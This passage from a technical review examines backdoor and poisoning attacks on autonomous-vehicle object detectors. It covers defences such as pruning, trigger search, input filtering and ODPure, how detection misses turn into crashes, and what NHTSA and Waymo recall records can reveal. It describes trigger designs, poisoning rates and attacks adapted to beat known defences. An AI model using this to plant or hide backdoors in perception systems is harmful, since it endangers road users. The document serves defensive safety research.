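Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, report that augmentation can make poisoning worse. Their paper is about connected and autonomous vehicles, but they trained a classifier to distinguish two classes of computer-designed objects, using 3,000 objects for training and 600 for testing. The experiments used no road scans, 3D detector or trigger.

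The team poisoned one class by randomly deleting half the points from some of its objects, leaving the labels correct. In one version they trained the classifier on these objects directly. In the other, they first trained a generative network on them and used its synthetic shapes for that class instead. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five runs:

| Poisoning rate | Trained on original objects | Trained on generated shapes |
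|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

These percentages understate the damage to the poisoned class because Lazrag and colleagues divide the additional misses by the number of test objects, only half of which belonged to that class. If they counted all 600 objects, 17.6% is about 106 misses among the 300 in the poisoned class, or 35%, compared with 12% for the original objects. Their other accuracy scores fit this reading.

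A generative network imitates its training data, so it presumably learned the damaged shapes and produced more of them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the developer instead added new examples that were known to be correct. The two results are compatible because augmentation can dilute poison if the additions come from a trusted source, but multiply it if they come from the suspect data. Such multiplication could matter to a developer who generates driving scenes from public recordings, but nobody seems to have tested it there.

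Lazrag and colleagues also estimate that the attack's effect on a vehicle's decision-making rises from 4% to 13%. They set some of the links in that calculation by hand, so the estimate is weak evidence of the effect on a real car.

### Pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning relies on the idea that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger and barely to clean data. The developer runs clean scenes through the network, removes the least active neurons, and then trains the network a little more on clean data. Anti-backdoor learning instead relies on networks' tendency to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Parsons and Li discuss both methods but tested neither, and there seem to be no published results on 3D detectors.

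Further training on trusted data often isn't enough by itself to remove a backdoor. Training on scenes the network already handles well hardly changes it, and the trusted scenes don't contain the trigger, so they don't correct the detector's response to the trigger. *BadDet* (2022) reports that transfer learning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a new task, did not fully remove backdoors from two image detectors. BadFusion's backdoor also remained after fine-tuning.

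Training a new detector from scratch on trusted data removes the backdoor, provided the data is clean. But a developer with enough trusted data for that would have little reason to use untrusted data. With a smaller trusted set, the developer could train a second, less accurate detector and look closely at any object that only the second one finds.

### Searching a trained detector for triggers

Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers, searches for backdoor triggers. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign almost any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the classifier may have a backdoor.

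Parsons and Li argue that this search doesn't suit a 3D detector. It needs a limited set of possible inputs and one trigger per class, but a physical trigger can have any shape and position, and the detector outputs a varying number of boxes. Moreover, in many of the attacks, the attacker wants no box at all.

Clean networks can also have patterns that change their answers. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) calls this the intrinsic backdoor problem and proposes a statistic to address it. A search on 3D detectors would very likely find such patterns too, since Tu and colleagues found that some objects placed on a car's roof hide the car even from a clean detector. The developer would need a clean detector for comparison to tell whether someone had planted the pattern. Finding an object that hides cars is useful for safety even if nobody planted the pattern.

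Recent work has extended model inspection to image detectors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) examines the detector's predictions before the step that removes overlapping boxes. The method requires only a few clean images and the number of training objects in each class. An older method, ODSCAN, inspects the model's internal parts. Zeng, Duan and colleagues object in *ODPure* (2026) that users of a rented model cannot inspect those parts, but a carmaker that trains its own detector can.

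### Checking and filtering scans on the road

STRIP and PointCRT check inputs for triggers while the model is running. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds through Additional Point* explains that STRIP overlays a suspect point cloud with clean ones, while PointCRT corrupts it to varying degrees. These changes should eventually alter a classifier's prediction for an object without a trigger. If the prediction stays the same, a trigger may be controlling it.

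PointCRT is difficult to apply to a detector. When a backdoor makes a car disappear, the detector outputs no box at that spot, but it also outputs no box for an empty stretch of road, however much PointCRT damages the scan. The method also needs clean reference samples.

*CloudFort* (2024) divides an object's point cloud into regions and combines several predictions, so that a trigger in one region has less influence. Parsons and Li note that this defence assumes a single object to classify. In a driving scene, the software would first have to find the object, which the backdoor prevents.

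A simpler defence is to filter suspicious points out of every scan before the detector processes it. A common filter deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours, but points on distant objects are normally far apart. If neighbouring laser measurements are 0.2° apart, points on a pedestrian are about 3.5 cm apart sideways at 10 m and 17 cm apart at 50 m. A filter that deletes any point without a neighbour within 10 cm would leave the near pedestrian intact but could erase most of the distant one, while Mirage's dense cluster would be more likely to survive.

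Deleting points at random avoids this bias but still leaves fewer points on people who already had few. Parsons and Li warn of this problem but don't measure it. They also note that researchers designed these filters for single objects with a few thousand points, while a driving scan has about 100,000.

Filters have stopped some triggers on classifiers but not others. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) gives results for 36 attacks with a point filter running, and 29 of them still succeeded at least 80% of the time. The other seven, with success rates from 1% to 65%, all used the same trigger type, one of four tested.

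Rotating the scan is another possible defence. In a survey of run-time attacks on 3D detectors cited by Parsons and Li, rotation was, on average, the most effective simple transformation, but it gave little protection once the attacker knew about it. It may also do little against a ball-shaped trigger like Mirage's, which looks much the same from every side.

### Comparing sensors and frames

Zhang and colleagues suggest using a camera or radar to find cars that the LiDAR detector misses, but they did not test this and expect attackers to adapt by targeting every sensor. Tsai and colleagues also caution that extra sensors help against random faults but much less against attacks designed for those types of sensor, and that sensor fusion still performs poorly when an attacker targets several sensors together.

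Tsai and colleagues also recommend a verified backup that takes over when the main software fails. But a backup trained on the same poisoned scans as the main software could have the same backdoor, even if its design is different, because Zhang and colleagues' attack worked on three different detector designs.

A backup that doesn't learn from data would avoid this. A backdoor removes a car's box but leaves the car's laser points in the scan. Simple software can group points that are close together and above the road into obstacles, as Autoware did in the closed-loop laser tests. A planner could then slow down for any large group without a box, though the planner would probably also slow down for bushes and exhaust fumes. There appears to be no published test of this check against a poisoned detector.

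The software can also compare consecutive frames. A car that was 20 m ahead a tenth of a second ago cannot have vanished, so a tracker can keep it in memory for a while. This helps if the trigger comes into view after the car does. If the trigger is on the car from the start, the tracker may never register the car. In Zhang and colleagues' first road test, the detector found the sedan in about 4% of scans. If the tracker needs two detections in a row and the misses are independent, it would register the sedan in about 9% of approaches lasting 62 scans. Real detections probably come in clusters, so the true figure could be quite different.

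### Run-time defences for image detectors

Most defences designed for detectors work on camera images. *BadDet* (2022) proposes Detector Cleanse, which examines the detector's output and discards suspicious images. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, which changes the foreground and background of each image and measures how much the detector's confidence varies. When a trigger is present, detections stay unusually stable as the background changes. *AutoDetect* (2025) detects poisoning attacks with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

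TRACE improved on earlier defences by 30% in a standard measure of how well a score separates triggered images from clean ones. That measure doesn't account for how rare triggers would be in traffic. At ten images a second, a 1% false alarm rate means 360 false alarms an hour from one camera. A car could not brake for each of them, and discarding the flagged images would leave gaps in what it detects.

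ODPure tries to repair the image instead. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and artificial snow, each at three strengths. A generative model then restores each copy, and the detector processes all of them. ODPure keeps only the boxes that appear in similar places in roughly ten or more copies.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on two image detectors and two collections of everyday photographs. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four combinations. The last column covers a trigger that imitates a real object, which they chose because the restoration step might rebuild it.

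| Attacker's aim | No defence | ODPure | ODPure, realistic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 88% to 95% | 2% to 17% | 20% to 46% |
| Object disappears | 69% to 100% | 19% to 28% | 18% to 35% |
| False object appears | 65% to 100% | 0% | 7% to 29% |

With ODPure, the detectors kept nearly all of their accuracy on ordinary objects. The team compared it with ZIP, a method for classifiers that they adapted for detectors. Against one wrong-class attack, ZIP lowered the success rate to 2.8%, but mAP was only 30.6%, compared with 52.0% for ODPure. Detectors need sharp edges to place their boxes, whereas a classifier can label a badly restored image correctly without them.

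Disappearing objects, the most dangerous failure for a car, were the hardest to recover when the attack used the ordinary trigger. Some of the remaining 19% to 28% may not be due to the trigger, since the detectors also miss objects when there is no trigger, and the rates were higher on the more difficult photographs.

Some kinds of damage weaken attacks much more than others. A moderate blur alone lowered the success rate of one disappearance attack to 34.5%, while artificial snow had almost no effect. Zeng and colleagues found plain, single-coloured triggers harder to remove than patterned ones, although ODPure still lowered the success rate of attacks that used plain triggers by more than 60%.

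The main obstacle to using ODPure in a car is the amount of computation it needs. With six cameras each taking ten images a second, it would have to restore 2,700 images every second. It seems better suited to checking recordings after a drive. It would need a new restoration model to work on LiDAR scans, because the current one was trained on photographs.

### Mirage and the standard defences

Parsons and Li expect most of these defences to fail against Mirage, but did not test any of them. Besides the dilution and filtering problems, they argue that reviewers will find no mismatch between the labels and the scene. They also considered searching the training scans for small, unusually bright clusters of points near cars, but they expect a simple brightness threshold to flag far too many harmless frames because traffic signs produce similar clusters throughout KITTI.

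These arguments are reasonable, especially those about the mismatch between classifiers and detectors, which affects every attack on a 3D detector. They are weaker as evidence about Mirage, since its trigger may also disrupt detectors trained on clean data. If so, removing all 16 poisoned frames would still leave pedestrians behind the cluster hard to detect. Training the detector on correctly labelled people with objects around them, as Zhang and colleagues did with cars, might then help more than any search for poisoned data.

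Parsons and Li call for defences designed for attacks like Mirage, either a screen that can tell the trigger from ordinary bright objects or a filter that does not remove distant people.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against an existing attack may fail once attackers design around it, as has already happened with point-cloud classifiers. Rotation and outlier removal weakened early triggers, and *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) introduced a trigger designed to survive both. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) tested its attack against augmentation, outlier removal and PointCRT.

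| Defence | Tested on | Attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects added in training | LiDAR detector | Not tried |
| Noise, compression, or weight penalty with fine-tuning | Camera-LiDAR detector | Not needed, as the ordinary attack survived |
| ODPure | Image detectors | Tried; up to 46% success with a realistic trigger |
| TRACE | Image detectors | Tried; the paper reports resistance |
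| Rotation and outlier removal | Point-cloud classifiers | Tried; later triggers survive them |

Defences designed for 3D detectors and published in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, if any exist. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' augmentation test would be a good first step because it needs no new method. Researchers could use more added scans, a trigger that differs from all the added objects, and a clean detector as a control.

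## When a detection failure leads to a crash

Most tests of attacks and defences score a detector one frame at a time, but a car brakes and steers based on a series of frames. A high failure rate may therefore be harmless, and a low one may still lead to a collision, depending largely on when the failures happen and how the rest of the software handles them.

### From detection to braking

The first stage after detection is tracking, which links detections of the same object across frames. A tracker typically starts a track only after several consecutive detections of an object and drops it only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings for two open-source driving systems. Baidu's Apollo needs four detections to start a track and six misses to drop it, while Autoware needs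 three detections and five misses. Tracking can therefore keep an already tracked object through a brief miss and filter out a false object that appears for only a frame or two, but it cannot restore an object the detector has never found.

Prediction software then estimates where each tracked object will go. It can enlarge a position error, because it can mistake a small shift over a few frames for movement. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested this on nuScenes recordings by shifting the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. The software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. But complete driving systems filter out some of these errors. In an earlier experiment, objects around a parked car caused the software to predict that the parked car would move, and the approaching car braked hard. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo would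 make no prediction for a stationary car.

The planner can ignore errors that do not affect the car's path. But if it receives no track for an obstacle in the lane, the control software cannot prevent a crash, because it only carries out the plan, although a separate emergency braking system might. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that a missed object leads to a collision only if it is close to the car and the detector keeps missing it. They group LiDAR backdoors with physical objects designed to evade LiDAR detection, and add that for this group the LiDAR result must also outweigh those from the other sensors. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in their survey, researchers had tested only 4 under sensor fusion.

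### Braking distance

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 m a second. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², it travels 6.9 m before the brakes act and another 16.1 m while braking, or about 23 m in total. If the software first detects a stationary obstacle at a shorter distance *d*, the car hits it at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - v\tau)}$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* is the braking rate and *τ* is the delay.

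| Obstacle first detected at | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 23 m | Stops just in time |
| 20 m | 22 km/h |
| 15 m | 35 km/h |
| 10 m | 45 km/h |
| Less than 6.9 m | 50 km/h |

A car that detects an obstacle only 3 m too late hits it at 22 km/h. Tracking can add to the delay. At ten scans a second, Apollo's fourth detection comes 0.3 s after the first, and the car moves another 4.2 m in that time. If the 0.5 s delay does not already include this wait, a car that first detects the obstacle at 23 m hits it at about 25 km/h.

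The road tests by Zhang and colleagues began 30 m from the sedan. From that distance, a car travelling at 50 km/h has only half a second, or about five scans, before it is too close to stop. Any later detection could only soften the impact. At 30 km/h, the same car needs 10 m to stop and would have about 24 scans in which to detect the sedan in time. How much the 96% failure rate matters therefore depends on the car's speed.

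### What a 90% failure rate means

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 90% of frames, and the car has ten frames to find it. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one detection would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But real misses are correlated, and a single detection is usually not enough to start a track.

The table gives the chance that the car registers the obstacle within the ten frames. The last column assumes that detections are perfectly correlated across frames rather than independent, so the detector finds the obstacle in either all ten frames of an approach or none.

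| Detections needed | Independent frames | All ten frames alike |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 10% |
| Three in a row (Autoware) | 0.7% | 10% |
| Four in a row (Apollo) | 0.06% | 10% |

If detection failures are correlated across frames, the car is more likely to miss the obstacle when it reacts to a single detection, but less likely to miss it when its tracker needs several detections in a row. A 90% failure rate per frame could mean that the car misses the obstacle in 35% of approaches or in more than 99%.

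The result also depends on whether the car was already tracking the obstacle when the failures began. Apollo's tracker drops an object after six missed detections in a row. If each frame fails independently of the others, the chance of this happening within ten frames is 74% at a 90% failure rate and 5% at a 50% failure rate.

### Misplaced and misnamed objects

A planner that leaves a safety margin can prevent a crash despite small position errors. The poisoned labels in the BadFusion experiments had a quarter of the true volume. If a box shrinks around its centre by the same proportion in every dimension, each side is 63% of its true length, and the back of a 4.5 m car appears 0.8 m farther away than it is. A self-driving car that plans to stop 2 m short would still avoid the car ahead, while one that plans no margin would hit it at about 11 km/h. The sides of the box also move in by 0.3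 m, so a stopped car that sticks slightly into the lane might appear to be outside it.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested a similar error in the CARLA driving simulator, with the planner and brakes responding to the detections. The attacker was a vehicle that shared false data with the car. When the attack made a stopped vehicle appear outside the lane, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases, with less than 1.5 s left before a collision instead of 2.6 s. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 s, or about 60 cm, from a collision.

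Larger errors can use up the whole braking distance. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes a camera attack that changed a real car's distance estimates by 16.2 m on average. In a test with the cruise control active, the car ran into a model of another car. If the software in the 50 km/h example always overestimated the distance by 16.2 m, it would not start braking until the obstacle was 6.8 m away, and the car would hit the obstacle before the brakes acted.

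A wrong class can disrupt tracking, because Apollo and Autoware both use an object's class when matching detections to tracks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in nuScenes recordings. After half a second, the tracker they used dropped the car's track and its movement history. The new "motorcycle" track was still too short for the software to predict a path, so the planner had no forecast for a car that the detector had found in every frame.

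A consistent misclassification is probably less disruptive, since the tracker can follow a person whom the detector always labels as a car. If the Mirage trigger made the detector alternate between reporting a car and missing the person entirely, the tracker might never form a stable track. Parsons and Li tested separate frames, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

### Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

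Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks on image detectors make a car run a stop sign. They printed signs that earlier researchers had designed to fool four detectors, then filmed them on a real road from 45 m to 4 m away. They measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance ranges, then dropped detections in a driving simulator to match those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard control software, and drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

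The attacks hid the stop sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but the car never ran it because it had always started tracking the sign before it needed to brake. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to brake, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 m away.

The 71% figure is misleading even as a measure of the detector, because it is an average over all nine distance ranges, including five in which the same detector never found an ordinary sign either. Averaged the same way, the detector's miss rate for the ordinary sign was 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

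Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake. Against one detector, YOLO v5, the redesign raised the share of missed frames from 41% to 62%. At 35 mph, the car ran the stop sign in 100% of trials, up from 0%. This is strong evidence that the timing of misses can matter more than their number.

The claim that the older attacks have no effect is less well supported. When the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6.0, one of these attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. This is probably because the braking distance at 35 mph rises from 20 m to 36 m, so the car has to detect the sign much earlier. Each condition had only ten runs, and ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. The simulation also treated missed detections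 as independent of each other, which makes long series of misses rarer than they would be on a road.

An older attack that uses a printed pattern on pedestrians to hide them did cause crashes. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. Across detectors, the rate was at most 20% at 25 mph and at least 60% at 35 mph.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, and found that such results do not generalise well. Their study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

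Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three attempts. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the attacks had to transfer from one research model to another.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason, though their results give this explanation little support. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after the team had shown it for one second and then hidden it for a minute, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. But the car without this memory resisted every attack, and the only car on which attacks succeeded had it.

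The tests also favoured the cars. At 5 mph, the software had about seven times as long to find each sign as it would at 35 mph, because an approach from 50 m takes 22 s instead of about 3 s. The team judged success by the dashboard display and did not test whether the cars braked.

This kind of memory is less useful for traffic than for signs, because vehicles and pedestrians move. A car that kept a parked van in memory for a minute might brake for the van after it had driven away.

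### Obstacles that the car never detects

Simulated cars crash when the detector misses an obstacle throughout the approach. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) tested Apollo with a traffic cone designed to go undetected by both sensors. The car drove at 30 km/h and hit the cone in all 100 runs.

Detection failures can also lead to crashes without an attacker. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searched for dangerous errors in Apollo and found eight collisions with obstacles. In one, the car hit a deer that the software never detected, although it avoided a pedestrian of normal height in the same situation. In another, the car hit a pedestrian half a second after first detecting them, which equals the entire delay before braking in the 50 km/h example.

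These tests show the danger of a poisoned 3D detector better than the stop-sign tests do, because they involve solid obstacles, a system with both camera and LiDAR, and missed detections that can last the whole approach. A trigger fixed to a vehicle could cause misses that last this long.

### Phantom objects and needless braking

A false object can also cause a crash, most obviously a rear-end collision. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested two cases in Apollo's simulation software. A false obstacle just ahead made a moving car brake hard, and another kept a car stopped at a traffic light. Apollo can overtake or steer around an obstacle, but these were too close, so it stopped instead.

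Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. The driver behind follows one second back, reacts after 1.5 s and brakes equally hard. The gap is 13.9 m, but the driver would need 20.8 m to avoid a collision. The cars collide with a speed difference of about 32 km/h, which is nearly the speed at which the car would hit a real obstacle detected at 15 m. With a two-second gap, the driver behind would stop in time.

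*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* simulated driving on 12 roads, and misplaced vehicles caused needless braking on 9 of them. The car slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, or about 3.3 m/s². This is roughly half the braking rate in the example, so the driver behind would have a better chance of avoiding a collision.

Backdoor studies on LiDAR detectors have mostly tried to hide or shrink objects, so there is little evidence about phantom objects caused by poisoning. In one of Parsons and Li's tests, with the car-shaped trigger, the detector reported 27 false cars in 200 test cases while still finding the real person. A self-driving car would probably brake only if a false car stayed in its path for several frames, and the test could not show whether any did.

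Changing the tracker's settings cannot solve both problems. If the tracker needs more detections to start a track, it ignores more phantom objects but reacts later to real ones. At 50 km/h and ten scans a second, each additional detection leaves the car 1.4 m less to brake in.

### Evidence on poisoned models

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published closed-loop test of a poisoned 3D object detector, on a road or in simulation. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of safety-critical driving scenarios, includes backdoor attacks but reports their effect on recognition, not on the car's driving.

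*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes the closest physical test, which used a poisoned network that finds lane markings in camera images. When the trigger was in view outdoors, the test vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees. This shows that a backdoor can cause a real crash, but a lane error probably affects steering more directly than a missing bounding box affects braking.

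In *BadDreamer*, the trigger corrupted a poisoned world model's prediction in 92.5% of cases, and the software that chooses the car's actions failed in 86.2%, so that software corrected few of the errors. Similar-looking controls without the exact trigger caused the same failure in 25% and 31% of cases, though some of these may be ordinary errors.

Researchers could run a closed-loop test of a poisoned 3D detector without a real car, using a simulator such as CARLA. They could drive a simulated car at several speeds towards a vehicle with the trigger, first with a clean detector and then with a poisoned one, and compare how often the car hits the vehicle and at what speed.

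### One detector in a whole fleet

If *N* cars with the same backdoored detector each drive *h* hours a day, meet an object that activates the backdoor *r* times an hour, and crash in a share *q* of those encounters, the expected number of crashes a day is

$$N \times h \times r \times q$$

In an invented example, 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, average one encounter per 10,000 hours of driving, and crash in a tenth of encounters. The fleet would have a crash every ten days on average. A single test car driving ten hours a day would take about 27 years to have one, so ordinary test drives would be very unlikely to reveal the fault.

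A backdoor most endangers a whole fleet if ordinary objects can activate it, which Zhang and colleagues' results with substitute objects suggest is possible. An attacker who has to place every trigger by hand can reach only a few cars at a time. A shared backdoor also makes it less useful for cars to check each other's detections, because if it makes one car miss an obstacle, another car with the same detector will probably miss it too.

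Tests on commercial cars give some idea of how far a fault might spread. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is probably too high, because they counted all sales of each brand, and a brand can use different systems in different models. The two attacks that worked on one car failed on the only other car in the study that could recognise stop signs, which came from a different brand. Poisoned data could affect several brands if their makers trained on the same dataset.

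A developer can limit the damage by installing a new release on a few cars first. But with the invented rates above, a trial on 50 cars would run for an average of 200 days before its first crash.

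## Crash and recall records, and the safety rules that apply to training data

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

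| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
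| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software never classified her as one. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It then treated her as stationary or assumed she would move along a lane like other traffic, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. Its software limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed about 42 m to stop. It was 74 m from the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact, which left enough room to stop if it had predicted her path correctly. By the time it recognised the emergency, about 22 m remained. It then held back emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because the company worried about false alarms. The car hit her at 63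 km/h.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including inadequate risk assessment. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

Nothing in this account suggests poisoning, and the software's design explains the failure without it. But the Tempe crash shows that misclassifying a person can be dangerous even when the detector locates them correctly. The detector reported an object in the right place for more than five seconds, and the pedestrian still died. Mirage, the attack by Parsons and Li, makes a detector report people as cars, so it could be dangerous too, even though this error seems less harmful than missing them entirely.

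Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, but even that much ordinary driving is a poor test of how a car responds to something it rarely encounters.

### Waymo's recalls

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can usually carry out a recall by updating their software.

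Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's movement and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The collisions are a small example of how a shared fault affects a fleet.

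In May 2024, another Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once. The perception software had to give the pole a "low damage score", the map had to lack a hard road edge beside it, the pole had to be in the car's path, and there had to be no other object nearby that the car would avoid. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, pointed out in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) that Waymo had not explained how the low score got through reviews, simulation and road testing. The need for all four conditions may partly explain this, since the car would not have hit the pole in a test with only three.

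Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a recall that followed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven of them, and Waymo later reported nine more, none with injuries. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them. A chain across a road returns few laser points, so a detector could plausibly miss it even if no one had tampered with the training data.

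Errors in construction zones have been harder to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 cases in which cars entered freeway construction zones, seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo had installed new software in all its driverless cars by the end of June.

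In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after more such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the US and issued two more recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and one for cars that respond wrongly to police directing traffic. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

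Some other recalls concern decisions the car makes after detecting a hazard. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detect a flooded lane and slow down but may not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stop for a school bus and then set off too soon.

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left this field blank or marked it "not reported" in its filings on the towed pickup, the pole, the chains and gates, and the construction zones. Waymo says which function failed, but not whether the failure came from too few training examples, bad labels or a hand-written rule.

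### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning the perception model of a vehicle on the road. The 2024 review *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found no reports of one. The NTSB does not list poisoning among the causes of the Tempe crash, and Waymo does not mention it when describing these defects.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely the records would be to reveal a real case. Let *P* be the chance, before looking at the records, that poisoning has caused a crash, and *d* the chance that the records would show it if it had. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

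$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{P\,(1-d)}{1-P\,d}$$

If *P* is 10% (an invented figure) and the records would reveal 90% of real cases, finding none lowers the probability to about 1%. If the records would reveal only 5% of real cases, finding none lowers it only to about 9.5%. There are several reasons to think that this share, *d*, is low.

Crash reports contain little about causes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes in which automated driving was active at any time from 30 seconds before the impact onward. They have five days to report a death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, or another serious outcome, and they report lesser damage monthly. They don't have to report near misses, so if a backdoor made a car swerve at the last moment but the car avoided a crash, the incident would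 not appear in the records.

The trade magazine FleetOwner described the original report form as a single page, with fields for the vehicle, the scene, the crash and its aftermath, and space for a short narrative. These fields would not show which data the developer used to train the detector. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. If several crashes involved the same poisoned release, NHTSA could still group them by version, but outside researchers might not be able to.

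The pole collision shows how little a crash report may explain. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the speed (8 mph) and describes the front of the car hitting the pole, but the damage score became public through the recall filing. The crash data also has basic errors. NHTSA acknowledges that some companies confused fully automated systems with driver assistance in earlier reports.

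A second reason is that a backdoor would leave little trace in the car's own data. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures during the fatal trip, and a backdoored detector probably wouldn't either, because it would be working as trained. The log would show a missing or wrong box, as it does after an ordinary mistake. To find the poisoning, investigators would need the training data or a clean detector for comparison, and they would have to suspect that some object in the scene was a trigger. That object might have left the scene by then, as the tow truck in Phoenix did after the first collision.

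Repairs can also hide the cause of a crash. Waymo updated the software in all affected cars within two weeks of the pole collision. A quick repair is good for safety, but if a developer responds to a crash by adding correctly labelled scans of similar scenes and retraining, the new data could weaken a backdoor, as Zhang and colleagues' test with harmless roof objects suggests. The developer might then never learn that the backdoor existed.

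The records are better evidence against backdoors that everyday objects would activate. Such a backdoor would make cars across a whole fleet keep failing in the same way, and NHTSA collects crash reports partly to find such patterns, according to its supporting statement on OMB.report. The agency opened its investigation of the chain and gate collisions even though nobody had been hurt. A rare trigger that an attacker places by hand would produce no such pattern.

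### What developers publish about their data

Developers publish little about who can change their training data. The most detailed public accounts are in papers on research datasets such as nuScenes and Waymo Open, and these papers stress the annotators' experience. Experienced annotators may notice some crude poisoning, but a dishonest one could still poison the data.

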